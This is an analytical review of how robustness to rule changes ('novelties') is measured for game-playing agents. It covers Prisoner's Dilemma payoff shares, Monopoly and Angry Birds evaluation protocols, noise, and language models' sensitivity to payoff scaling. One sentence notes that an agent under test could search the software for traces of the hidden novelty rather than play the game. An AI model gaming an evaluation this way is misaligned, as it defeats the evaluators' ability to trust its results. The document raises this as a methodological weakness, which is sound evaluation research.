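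They also write that novelty 20 makes cooperation the dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the other player does. This too is true only of shares. In points, an agent facing a cooperator gets 1,110 by defecting and 6 by cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 15,200 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The best move is the opposite of the other player's, so neither choice is dominant. Defector has a tenth of Tit for Tat's average share but seven times its points.

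Normalising is useful because raw points cannot be compared across games with different payoffs. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100, as in the study's novelty 1, gives every agent 100 times as many points without changing their relative performance. One could remove the effect of scale by dividing an agent's points by the most that any strategy could have earned against the same opponent. Unlike a drop in share, this ratio measures regret.

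Matches against Cooperator show the difference. Under novelty 20, Defector's share falls from 1 to 0.068, but it has no regret, because its 111,000 points are the most that any agent could get from an opponent that always cooperates. Tit for Tat's share stays at exactly 0.5, which looks perfectly robust, but it earns only 600 of the 111,000 points available. At baseline it earned 600 of a possible 1,000.

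The measured damage also depends on the choice of score. Kejriwal and colleagues don't prescribe one. They call the win ratio (the proportion of games an agent wins) a sound choice for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in poker they use each player's share of the cash. The next table shows the same matches under novelty 20 scored in three ways, with draws counted as half a win.

| Score, baseline → novelty 20 | Cooperator | Defector | Tit for Tat | Global impact |
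|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points | 0.250 → 0.716 | 0.762 → 0.071 | 0.488 → 0.713 | 0.461 |
| Share of rounds won | 0.250 → 0.750 | 0.753 → 0.248 | 0.498 → 0.503 | 0.337 |
| Matches won | 0.250 → 0.750 | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.250 → 0.750 | 0.667 |

Tit for Tat plays differently from Defector only in the first round. That round barely affects Tit for Tat's score if the score counts rounds, but if the winner of the match takes everything, the same round decides the result and Tit for Tat's score triples. A claim that a strategy is robust therefore means little without the scoring rule.

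### Which opponents and which novelties count

Per-agent robustness gives every opponent equal weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that agents that look different may have identical skills, so a plain average can count the same skill many times. If a second copy of Tit for Tat joins the three agents above, Cooperator's baseline score rises from 0.250 to 0.333 and the global impact of novelty 20 falls from 0.461 to 0.306, although neither the game nor any agent has changed. The study's pool of thirty agents includes several variants of Tit for Tat and three Q-learners, many of which will behave alike against many opponents even though they are not exact copies.

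Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. It treats the agent matrix as a game in which two players each pick an agent and receive that agent's score against the other's pick. The game's Nash equilibrium gives the weights for the average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. In the baseline example, Defector is the best pick whatever the other player picks, so it gets all the weight. Every agent's rating is therefore its share against Defector: 0 for Cooperator, 0.476 for Tit for Tat and 0.5 for Defector itself. Adding copies of Tit for Tat would not change these ratings.

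Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first rating that is unaffected by copies of a strategy in games with any number of players and any payoffs. The method finds a joint plan of play from which nobody gains by switching, choosing among such plans one where switching leads to the largest losses. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is at most zero. With a rating like this, researchers could compare agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma by points instead of shares, and could include four-player Monopoly.

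Neither method was designed for before-and-after comparisons. Under novelty 20, Defector becomes the worst pick, so all the weight in a Nash average moves to Cooperator and Tit for Tat. An agent's rating may then change partly because it faces a different set of opponents. If designers know roughly which agents their own will meet, it seems better to weight opponents by how often they will appear and keep those weights fixed.

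The choice of novelties raises a similar problem for the t-test, which treats an agent's twenty robustness values as independent draws from a larger population of novelties. Kejriwal and colleagues chose the twenty payoff changes themselves, and some are near-duplicates. Novelties 1 and 2 multiply every payoff by the same number, which leaves the shares unchanged. Six others (9, 10, 11, 12, 17 and 18) set S equal to T, so both players get the same payoff in every round and finish every match with a share of 0.5. Eight of the twenty values therefore carry no information about how well an agent copes with change.

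The measured effect of novelty can depend heavily on which novelties are tested, as Cooperator's results show. Its share against Tit for Tat is always 0.5 and its share against Defector is S/(S + T), so in the three-agent pool its robustness under any novelty is the average of these two numbers. Over the study's twenty novelties, its robustness averages 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Compared with the baseline of 0.250, that gives t ≈ 5.3, a highly significant change. But Cooperator scores exactly 0.250 in the five novelties where S stays at zero (1, 2, 3, 4 and 19), so a list made up only of such novelties would have shown no effect on it.

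The test can also miss large effects, because it compares only means. Suppose an agent with a baseline of 0.5 scores 0.2 under half of the novelties and 0.8 under the other half. Its mean is still 0.5, so the test finds no shift, although the agent is extremely sensitive to the payoffs. Kejriwal and colleagues found no significant shift in two agents and took this as a sign that the novelties did not affect them. The spread of each agent's values, which they also plot, is better evidence for that conclusion.

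### The GNOME protocol

Matrices compare one complete tournament with another. The Monopoly simulator GNOME instead introduces the novelty partway through a series of games, so that evaluators can also see whether an agent notices and recovers. In the SAIL-ON procedure that Kejriwal and Thomas describe, an agent built by an outside team plays the series against three of GNOME's stock agents, which do not adapt. Games before game k follow the default rules, and all later games, including game k, contain the novelty. The team does not know k, which varies within a narrow range. In one example, the series has 40 games and k is 10.

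The main measure is the win ratio, the fraction of games the agent wins. Evaluators record it before the novelty, over all the games after it, and again towards the end of the series. The late ratio is meant to capture how well the agent plays once it has had time to react. For an agent with a fixed strategy, it should match the ratio over all the games after the novelty, apart from luck, unless the agent's opponents adapt. The agent must also send a yes-or-no signal when it is confident that something has changed. This is harder with a loaded die, which the agent can detect only statistically, than with a third die, which is obvious.

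A novelty may vary at random. For example, the evaluators might randomly choose between three and five dice for each game, keeping that range for the rest of the series. This stops an agent from memorising one altered rule.

Luck makes a single series of games nearly useless for measuring the damage. Over nine games, an agent that wins a quarter of its games on average will often have a win ratio 14 percentage points above or below that. Kejriwal and Thomas therefore run several series for each novelty and report standard errors.

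The protocol's most distinctive feature is that the developers do not know what will change. Kejriwal and Thomas publish an example generator so that teams can practise, but keep secret the one used in evaluations, which draws on a library of 45 to 50 novelties. In The Conversation's *Embrace the unexpected*, a SAIL-ON researcher says the gold standard for this kind of work is a test that even the system's designers could not have foreseen, and likens such tests to randomised controlled trials of drugs.

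Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* that their agent played series of 100 games. Even when they published the results, they knew only the broad class and difficulty of the novelties it had faced. As SAIL-ON intended, this secrecy led them to write an agent with few tuned constants. It evaluates a position using the current rents, dice probabilities and other game values as inputs.

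However, Holder and colleagues note that hidden novelties and generators make it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically release small sets of used novelties, which helps teams learn, but each release makes the remaining ones easier to guess. The protocol also relies on good faith, since an agent could look for traces of the novelty in the software instead of in the game.

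A fixed strategy such as Tit for Tat cannot prepare for new payoffs, so the test does not need to hide them from it. But it does matter whether the same people choose both the agents and the novelties, as they did in the 2026 study. The Prisoner's Dilemma agents at least came from a public library of more than 200 strategies, whereas the team assembled its own set of ten for poker. A stricter design would have one group fix the list of agents before another group chose the novelties.

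### Comparing fixed and adaptive agents

A win ratio can fall because the agent plays badly or because the new rules make winning harder for everyone. To separate these cases, Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, sort novelties by the best performance still possible. After a "bonus" novelty, the best agents can score more than a baseline agent scored before; after a "hazard" novelty, they can only score less; and after a "neutral" one, about the same. An agent may therefore seem to do well after a bonus novelty without adapting, or seem to fail after a hazard novelty despite playing perfectly.

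Pinto and colleagues' solution is to have an adaptive agent and a non-adaptive baseline agent face the same novel tasks. In the final SAIL-ON metrics, as Holder and colleagues give them, α is the adaptive agent, β the baseline agent and P the average performance:

- **Novelty reaction performance:** NRP = P(α, after) / P(β, before)
- **Performance task improvement:** PTI = P(α, after) / [P(α, after) + P(β, after)]

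A PTI above 0.5 means the adaptive agent did better under the new conditions. Evaluators calculate it over all the tasks after the change, and separately over the first 10% and last 10% of them. PTI resembles a payoff share but does not have the same flaw, because the two agents do not play each other and both can do well.

Pinto and colleagues tried earlier versions of these measures on Angry Birds, a physics puzzle in which the player launches birds at pigs. They tested two agents on 18 novelties, with 50 trials each. In each trial an agent played 10 to 20 normal levels and then 100 altered ones. After one hazard novelty, one agent's reaction score was only 0.12, where 0.5 would have matched the baseline agents' performance before the novelty. On the last ten levels it scored 0.74 when compared with the baseline agents on those same levels, meaning it earned nearly three times their points.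 The agent seems to have failed if judged only by the first score, even though it was apparently coping with the novelty far better than the baseline agents.

The natural way to assess a fixed strategy is to use it as β. The ratio P(β, after) / P(β, before) gives its drop in performance, and PTI indicates how much of that drop was avoidable. If an adaptive agent does better under the new rules, at least that much performance was available. The gap between the two agents is only a lower bound on regret, because the best possible strategy might do better still.

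Papers define "novelty reaction performance" differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Kejriwal and Thomas define it as the percentage change in an agent's own win ratio. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues divide by the baseline agent's win ratio before the novelty, as in the formula above. Pinto and colleagues use P(α, after) / [P(β, before) + P(α, after)].

Detecting a novelty has its own measures. Pinto and colleagues count a trial as correctly detected if the agent raises the alarm after the change and never before it. They also record how many altered tasks the agent needed to detect the change. They reject ordinary accuracy because it depends on the number of tasks before and after the change. In one of their cases, an agent's accuracy was 93% although it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. In another, accuracy was 14% although the agent detected the change correctly in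 54% of trials and never raised a false alarm.

An agent can play well without detecting novelties reliably. In Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' evaluation, the agent won 76% of its games before any novelty and 82% under one group of hard novelties, though it correctly detected only 32% of them. A fixed strategy without a detector scores zero on detection however much damage a novelty does, so detection scores can't measure that damage.

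*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a different reference point, an agent that acts at random. In its simulator, a single agent moves around a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. Its "resilience" measure is the old, unadapted agent's performance in the new world minus the random agent's performance. Three other measures concern learning: performance after one episode in the new world, the number of steps until performance settles, and the level at which it settles.

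In Balloch and colleagues' demonstration, a reinforcement-learning agent trained for 500,000 steps in a world where one of two keys opened the door. After training, the other key opened it instead. The agent's resilience was 0.05, barely better than acting at random, which always earned zero. A fixed agent would have stayed at 0.05, but this one scored 0.22 after one episode of further learning and settled at around 0.8 after about 300,000 more steps.

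Only resilience applies to fixed strategies, but it is a useful addition to the other measures because it compares the agent with random play. If an agent's earnings drop from 0.9 to 0.5, its skill still helps if random play earns 0.1 in the new world, but is worthless if random play also earns 0.5. NovGrid assumes that the agent's task and rewards stay the same, so it cannot represent the payoff changes of the 2026 study. It also doesn't include other agents.

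### Choosing novelties by the damage they do

*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) describes a way to measure a novelty's effect before using it to test other agents. A program generates a hundred or more possible changes from a formal description of a game. A developer picks promising ones, builds them into the simulator and checks how they affect a baseline agent. If the agent's results hardly change, the developer revises or drops the novelty. The paper defines a novelty's "viability" as the change in the baseline agent's win rate, in either direction. A change of 0.66% to 4% is low, 4% to 9% is medium, and more than 9% is high.

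They ran 20 Monopoly tournaments of 10,000 games each without any novelty to measure normal variation. The baseline agent won 6,943 games on average, with a standard deviation of 46, about what chance alone would produce. That is 0.66% of its average wins, so the lower threshold is only one standard deviation, and roughly a third of tournaments would exceed it even if the novelty did nothing. The low threshold didn't affect their results, since eleven of the twelve Monopoly novelties they report had high viability and the other had medium viability.

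Viability and global impact both measure the size of the change a novelty causes, regardless of its direction. Viability takes less work to measure because it needs only one agent of interest and a few tournaments. But the result depends on that agent, and a novelty that doesn't affect the baseline agent may severely reduce another's performance. A set of novelties from which developers have removed the harmless ones is useful for telling agents apart, but it cannot show how often an unexpected change does harm. If fixed agents lose performance under most of the novelties in such a set, the selection is part of the reason.

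Bercasio and colleagues list three properties of a good novelty: it affects the agent's performance, it changes what the agent observes, and it changes which strategies succeed. Only the third concerns whether a better strategy would have helped. Novelty 12 in the 2026 study lacks this property because it sets all four payoffs to 100, so every strategy earns the same. It still has a global impact because it changes payoff shares.

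### Crashes, endless games and aborted missions

A software failure can also cause a low score. Suppose a Monopoly novelty introduces a new colour for two properties, and an agent looks up colours in a table that does not contain it. The program may crash and lose every game, even though its strategy would have worked as well as before. The win ratio alone does not show whether the agent crashed or played badly. Kejriwal and Thomas try to prevent such failures by using a modular simulator and giving each agent a trial period before the formal evaluation. Balloch and colleagues avoid them by keeping the number of actions and the format of the observations constant.

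For the owner of a deployed system, a crash is as much a failure as a bad decision. But the two need different repairs, so a study of strategies should report them separately. Otherwise a test of fixed strategies may instead measure how carefully someone wrote the code that reads the game state.

The win ratio is also hard to apply to games that never finish. Kejriwal and Thomas found that if all but two properties have the same colour, the players often cannot bankrupt each other and the game tends to go on forever. Evaluators then need a time limit and a rule for scoring unfinished games, and the scoring rule can affect which agents appear robust.

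How badly an agent fails also matters. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a simulated mission in which a fighter jet must destroy a target. The agent scores 1 if it destroys the target in the time allowed without friendly casualties, 0.5 if it gives up the attack but loses nobody, and 0 if there are casualties or time runs out. A plain win ratio would score the last two outcomes the same, although an agent that turns back safely has done much less harm.

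A fixed-strategy agent may succeed without detecting the novelty, so a 1 should not count as proof that the agent detected and understood it, as it does in the scoring scheme.

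## How do fixed strategies fare when the payoffs or the noise change in a repeated game?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma part of their 2026 study, Kejriwal and colleagues tested thirty agents under the default payoffs and twenty altered sets, with 100 rounds per match. Cooperator and Defector varied most, with average payoff shares ranging from about 0.35 to about 0.65 across the altered sets. Tit for Tat and its variants stayed within a narrow range. A few agents fell in between, such as Punisher, which responds to an opponent's defections by defecting for a proportionate period.

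In the study's t-test, 27 of the 30 agents shifted significantly from their baseline at the 99% level, and one more did at the 95% level. The two that did not were Appeaser, which changes its move each time the opponent defects, and Adaptive Tit for Tat, which keeps a running estimate of how cooperative its opponent is. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to their strategic logic, and count Tit for Tat among the more sophisticated strategies. But much of the pattern follows from how the researchers score a match.

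### Why the payoff shares moved

Most of the thirty agents choose their moves without using the payoffs. Apart from random choices, they make the same moves under every novelty, so for them the experiment is in effect a single tournament scored in 21 ways. How their scores must change can therefore be derived from the scoring rule alone, as shown below, although the study does not include this derivation.

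Take one match and count its rounds by what the two players did. Let n_CC be the number of rounds in which both cooperated and n_DD the number in which both defected. Let n_DC be the number in which the agent defected and the other player cooperated, and n_CD the reverse. The agent's points are then R·n_CC + S·n_CD + T·n_DC + P·n_DD, and the other player's are R·n_CC + T·n_CD + S·n_DC + P·n_DD. The terms with R and P are the same for both players, so the agent's lead is (n_DC − n_CD)(T − S). If V is the total number of points the two players collect, the agent's share is

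share = 0.5 + (n_DC − n_CD)(T − S) / (2V)

R and P appear only inside V, so they can widen or narrow the gap between the players but can't change who is ahead. That depends on the sign of T − S. The twenty novelties therefore fall into three groups:

| Payoffs | Novelties | What happens to the shares | Global impact in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| T above S | 1, 2, 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 | The same player stays ahead | Minimal for 1, 2 and 3 |
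| T equal to S | 9, 10, 11, 12, 17, 18 | Both players get 0.5 | Moderate for 10, 11, 17 and 18 |
| S above T | 5, 6, 7, 8, 14, 15, 20 | The players swap places | High for all seven |

The seven novelties that Kejriwal and colleagues single out for high impact are the seven with S above T. Under the formula, these must also have a higher impact than the novelties with equal T and S. Suppose an agent has a share of 0.7 in a match at baseline. If T equals S, its share moves by 0.2, to 0.5. If S exceeds T, its share falls below 0.5, so it moves by more than 0.2. The shift is likewise larger when S exceeds T in every match between payoff-blind agents that was uneven at baseline. Novelties 9 and 12 must have the same global impact as novelties 10, 11, 17 and 18, since all six turn every cell of the agent matrix into 0.5.

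The formula also holds for agents that use the payoffs, such as the three Q-learners, but new payoffs may change their moves and therefore the counts. Few of the thirty agents use the payoffs, and even if four do, three quarters of the pairings include none of them.

Cooperator and Defector have the widest spreads because their n_CD and n_DC counts are the most lopsided. Cooperator never defects, so its n_DC is always zero, while its n_CD equals the number of times its opponent defects. Defector never cooperates, so its n_CD is always zero, while its n_DC equals the number of times its opponent cooperates. A change in T − S therefore affects the shares of these two strategies most.

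### Tit for Tat's narrow spread

Tit for Tat is at the opposite extreme. It defects exactly when the opponent defected in the previous round, so the opponent's total defections equal Tit for Tat's, or exceed them by one if the opponent defects in the last round. Rounds in which both defect add one to each total, so n_CD either equals n_DC or exceeds it by one, however long the match.

It has been known for decades that when T exceeds S, Tit for Tat can draw a match or lose it by the value of one exchange, but can never win. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) recorded no wins for Tit for Tat in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies. When S exceeds T, Tit for Tat can draw or win by that margin, but can never lose.

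Tit for Tat's share thus stays close to 0.5 unless a single exchange is worth a large part of the match. Against Defector, its share is within 0.025 of 0.5 under seventeen of the twenty novelties. The exceptions are novelties 3 (0.27), 8 (0.75) and 20 (0.93), where the first round, in which Tit for Tat cooperates and Defector does not, outweighs many or all of the 99 rounds of mutual defection that follow. Averaging over 29 opponents reduces the effect of these cases, because Tit for Tat settles into mutual cooperation with many of those opponents and gets exactly 0.5.

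Tit for Tat looks steady mostly because of how it is scored. The measure is based on the difference between the two players' points, which hardly changes for an agent that trades unanswered defections almost one for one. An agent that alternated between giving up a large payoff and denying its opponent one would look just as robust.

The significance tests need similar care, because the figure of 27 out of thirty is a poor guide to how much performance the agents lost. Thirteen of the twenty novelties either level the shares or reverse them, which pulls an agent's average over the whole list towards 0.5. Any agent that started well above or below 0.5 will therefore tend to register a shift, and Appeaser and Adaptive Tit for Tat probably did not because they started near 0.5. Tit for Tat registered a significant shift even though it was among the steadiest agents. The t-test divides the shift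 by the agent's own spread, so even a tiny shift can be significant for a steady agent.

### Shares and missed points

Global impact can be high even when an agent could not have done better by playing differently. Under novelty 14, R and T are both 10, while S and P are both 1,000. An agent therefore receives 10 points whenever the other player cooperates and 1,000 whenever the other player defects, regardless of its own move. Defector's share against Cooperator falls from 1 to 0.01, but it has no regret in this match, as under novelty 20.

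Novelty 19 is the opposite case. It raises R to 8,520 and T to 1,011, and leaves S at zero. Defector still takes all the points in its match with Cooperator, so its share of the points, which is the study's measure, stays at 1. But it now earns 1,011 per round, almost nine tenths less than the 8,520 it would have earned by cooperating.

Defecting remains a best reply to both of the other player's moves under nine of the twenty novelties (1, 2, 3, 4, 12, 13, 14, 16 and 17). Under the other eleven, cooperating is the better reply to at least one move. Those eleven are spread across the three groups in the table, so the size of a novelty's global impact is a poor guide to whether a fixed strategy has become a bad one.

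Novelty 20 (R = 6, S = 15,200, T = 1,110, P = 1) shows how payoff shares and points can favor different strategies. Cooperation is dominant only in shares, where a single round yields 0.5 instead of 0.07 against a cooperator and 0.93 instead of 0.5 against a defector. In points, the best move is the opposite of the other player's, and in the only symmetric equilibrium each player cooperates with probability 0.93. Two players who took turns defecting would do far better than at that equilibrium, averaging 8,155 points each per round. Two who always cooperated would get 6 points each per round, but their payoff shares would also be 0.5.

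The choice of score had already made Axelrod's tournaments harder to interpret. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-analysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* Tit for Tat had won it with an average of 504 points per match, but when they ranked the same fifteen programs by the number of opponents each had outscored, Tit for Tat came last with none. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. In a noisy tournament of 223 programs held in 2004, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more of their opponents tended to collect fewer points. Similarly, Harper and colleagues found that Defector won about 162 of its 175 matches, but none of the fifteen highest scorers was among the fifteen strategies with the most wins.

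Payoff shares, like wins, reward an agent for keeping its opponent's score low, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they can favour a different kind of strategy from the one that would earn the most points.

A fixed strategy's ranking can change with the payoffs, because an agent's total score is the number of times each of the four outcomes occurred, weighted by its payoff and summed. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoff matrices produced different winners. They suspect, but did not test, that Tit for Tat would lose first place if the temptation to defect and the loss from being exploited were both very large, because a single defection after a long spell of cooperation would then wipe out all its gains.

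The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and had the group winners play a final. Tit for Tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while another program, T&C, won 30%.

### Noise and uncertain endings

Unlike a payoff change, noise alters the moves that Tit for Tat copies. In a noisy tournament, the simulator flips each intended move with a fixed probability, so a player who meant to cooperate sometimes defects. If this happens once between two Tit for Tat players, the other player retaliates in the next round, the first copies the retaliation a round later, and the two keep punishing each other in turn. Only another flipped move can end the cycle, and it may produce mutual defection instead of restoring cooperation.

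At any noise rate above zero, two Tit for Tat players in the long run spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. With the payoffs most common in the literature (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), each then averages 2.25 points per round, compared with 3 without noise. A lower noise rate does help in finite matches. Over 200 rounds, the expected average is about 2.46 with 1% noise and 2.29 with 5%, so the first percentage point of noise lowers the average about three times as much as the next four together.

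The broadest evidence on noise comes from *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), which reports more than 45,600 simulated tournaments using 195 strategies from the Axelrod library. Each trial ran four tournaments with between 3 and 195 randomly chosen strategies: a standard one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one in which every round had some probability of being the last, and one with both noise and an uncertain ending. Random selection is better than a single fixed pool because a strategy cannot owe its rank to a few convenient opponents.

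They summarise each strategy by its median normalised rank across all the tournaments it entered. The normalised rank is a strategy's place divided by the number of its rivals, so 0 means first and 1 means last. The main results cover noise rates and ending probabilities of at most 10%. The table gives the medians for the five leaders in standard play and for DBS, a strategy written for noisy games. A dash means the strategy fell outside the top fifteen.

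| Strategy | Standard | Noise | Uncertain ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.043 | – |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.000 | – |
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 0.011 | – | 0.049 | – |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | 0.022 | – | – | – |
| DBS | 0.071 | 0.000 | – | – |

Of the fifteen best strategies in standard tournaments, nine stayed in the top fifteen when noise was added and four when match length was uncertain. Only one, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, stayed there when both changes were combined, but that comparison covers only 117 tournaments. Success in standard play therefore somewhat predicts success under moderate noise, but predicts it much less well when match length is uncertain.

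In some cases the violated assumption is easy to identify. BackStabber and DoubleCrosser read the number of rounds from the simulator and defect in the last two. Both rank in the top fifteen when the length is fixed, with or without noise, but neither does when it is uncertain. In other cases, a trait that helps under standard conditions becomes a handicap. In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more tended to place better (a correlation of −0.32 with normalised rank, where lower is better). They tended to place worse under noise (+0.30), and this tendency was stronger when the length was also uncertain (+0.60).

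Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy does well everywhere, and that the most broadly successful strategies tend to be those designed or trained for noise. They also found almost no correlation (−0.003) between whether a strategy uses the game's payoffs in its decisions and its rank in standard play. But every tournament had the same payoffs, so this result does not show whether using them would help after a payoff change.

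### How the range of noise changes the ranking

An earlier analysis of the same data, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), shows how much rankings depend on the conditions included. It ranked the strategies over noise rates from 0 to 100%. At 50% noise, every strategy plays at random. Above 50%, a strategy does the opposite of what its designer intended more often than not, and at 100% it always does. Grumpy, whose moves depend on the balance between its opponent's cooperations and defections, ranked first. Tit for 2 Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, came third.

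These strategies ranked highly because of tournaments with noise above 50%, and did poorly in the others. When Glynatsi and Knight kept only the 5,661 tournaments with less than 50% noise, none of the original top fifteen strategies stayed in the top fifteen, and a strategy called MEM2 came first. In the 2024 version, which limits noise to 10%, DBS comes first under noise, making it the third different winner from the same data set, and MEM2 is not in the top fifteen.

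Rankings also depend on how likely a match is to end after each round. If that probability can range from 0 to 100%, many matches last only a round or two, which leaves no time for retaliation, and Defector has the second-best median rank, 0.014. If the probability is capped at 10%, matches last at least ten rounds on average, and Defector drops out of the top fifteen in favour of trained strategies and strategies that cooperate until provoked and then hold a grudge.

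The 10% limit is reasonable, since a designer is unlikely to meet a channel that inverts most messages. But it rests on a judgement about which changes are plausible, and designers do not know this in an open world. A claim that a strategy is robust to noise needs to state the noise rates it covers.

### Strategies trained with and without noise

Harper and colleagues had created many of the leading strategies a few years earlier. They started from general templates, such as lookup tables, small neural networks and finite-state machines (sets of internal states, each with a move and rules for which state comes next). An evolutionary algorithm then varied a template's settings, kept the best performers against a large collection of opponents, and repeated this for 500 generations by default. For the Gambler strategies, whose lookup tables contain probabilities, they used a particle swarm algorithm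 instead. All of these strategies are fixed because they do not learn during play.

For some templates, Harper and colleagues trained one version without noise and another in games with 5% noise. They then entered both versions in tournaments under each condition, with 200 rounds per match. The first four strategies below form two such pairs. "FSM 16" is a finite-state machine with sixteen states, and "ANN 5" is a neural network with five hidden nodes.

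| Strategy | Mean points per round, no noise | Mean points per round, 5% noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | 2.952 | 2.375 | 0.577 |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 2.919 | 2.515 | 0.404 |
| Evolved ANN 5 | 2.912 | 2.410 | 0.502 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | 2.864 | 2.534 | 0.330 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 2.573 | 0.284 |
| Omega Tit for Tat | 2.841 | 2.387 | 0.454 |

Every strategy scored lower with noise. Part of the loss is probably unavoidable, because noise breaks up the mutual cooperation that earns most of the leading strategies close to 3 points per round. The strategies trained with noise lost less. For the finite-state machine, this training lowered the score by 0.033 points per round without noise and raised it by 0.140 with noise. For the neural network, it lowered the score by 0.048 without noise and raised it by 0.124 with noise.

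These figures give a rough estimate of when training with noise is worthwhile. Of the two finite-state machines, the noise-trained one is the better choice if there is more than a 19% chance that the game will have 5% noise rather than none. For the neural networks, the threshold is 28%. Both thresholds assume that the opponents are like those in the tournament and that no other noise rate can occur.

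Training with noise did not always succeed. A Gambler strategy that Harper and colleagues trained with noise scored only 2.371, less than two hand-written strategies, Omega Tit for Tat, which tries to break cycles of retaliation, and Spiteful Tit for Tat, which defects permanently after two defections in a row. Harper and colleagues suggest that a table based on the last two rounds cannot distinguish an accident from a probe, an apology or a retaliation. Noisy training adds little when a template cannot represent these differences, but it can help a template with more memory.

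DBS took first place in about three quarters of the tournaments with 5% noise. It analyses its opponent's behaviour and tries to distinguish accidental moves from intended ones, which takes about six times as much computing time as the noise-trained finite-state machine. But at its default settings, which include an assumed noise rate, it does not win with 1% noise. (Glynatsi and colleagues infer from its median rank of 0 that it won every noisy tournament it entered, but a median of 0 implies only that it won at least half.) Even a strategy designed for noise thus relies on an assumption about noise that may not hold in a new environment.

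### Payoff scaling and language models

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number preserves every best reply and every equilibrium, and it cannot affect the moves of a rule that ignores payoffs. In principle it should not affect a Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero either, because the estimates scale by the same factor and keep their order.

Language models do not have this guarantee. The payoffs appear in their prompts as numerals, and any change in the text can change the output, even if the weights and the prompt format are fixed. Two experiments have tested this, and the models' behaviour changed in both.

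In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. As the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large tended to defect less. The effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku was weak and inconsistent.

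These results are hard to interpret. The payoffs were penalties that the players should have kept low, but the article labels them as if they were rewards. When discussing total penalties, the article also reports that defection rose at the smallest scale for all the models, which does not fit the description of Mistral Large. With Vietnamese prompts at the smallest scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently tried to maximise its penalties, so the experiment may have measured a misreading of the task there more than a response to the stakes.

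*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives a clearer answer. It tested five newer models at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation in which each player tries to minimise a penalty over ten rounds. At the default scale, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator 10. Each model played against itself in five languages, and one line of the prompt told each player that it was cooperative or selfish. The study covered 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

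Every model's cooperation rate depended on the scale:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

A range is never negative, so sampling error alone would produce some spread. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and compared the real range with the shuffled ones. The real range was larger than chance could readily explain for every model. The p-value was 0.0025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.0005 for the other four, which is the smallest possible value in this test.

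The models changed in different directions as the penalties grew. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative, while Qwen3 became slightly less so. These changes partly cancel out, so the average over all five models varies by only 0.154, while three of the models individually vary by more. The average therefore understates how sensitive a particular model can be.

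Most of the change occurred at or below the default scale. From there up to 1,000 times the default, the models showed no common trend. This makes it less likely that they were responding to the stakes themselves, and Han and colleagues note that the pattern does not resemble the modest effects of higher stakes on people. They suggest several other explanations, which their design cannot tell apart. Numbers below one are rarer in text, and models split them into tokens differently. The story and the personality line stay the same while the penalties shrink, so they may influence the models' choices more. The companies' further training of their models and distorted patterns of human behaviour in the training text may also matter.

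The payoff scale also changed the effect of an explicit instruction. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when called cooperative, GPT-5.4 Nano showed no effect, and both Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 still cooperated more when called selfish. A developer who tested such an instruction with penalties of 2 and 6 could therefore find its effect reversed in a system that expressed the same penalties as 0.02 and 0.06.

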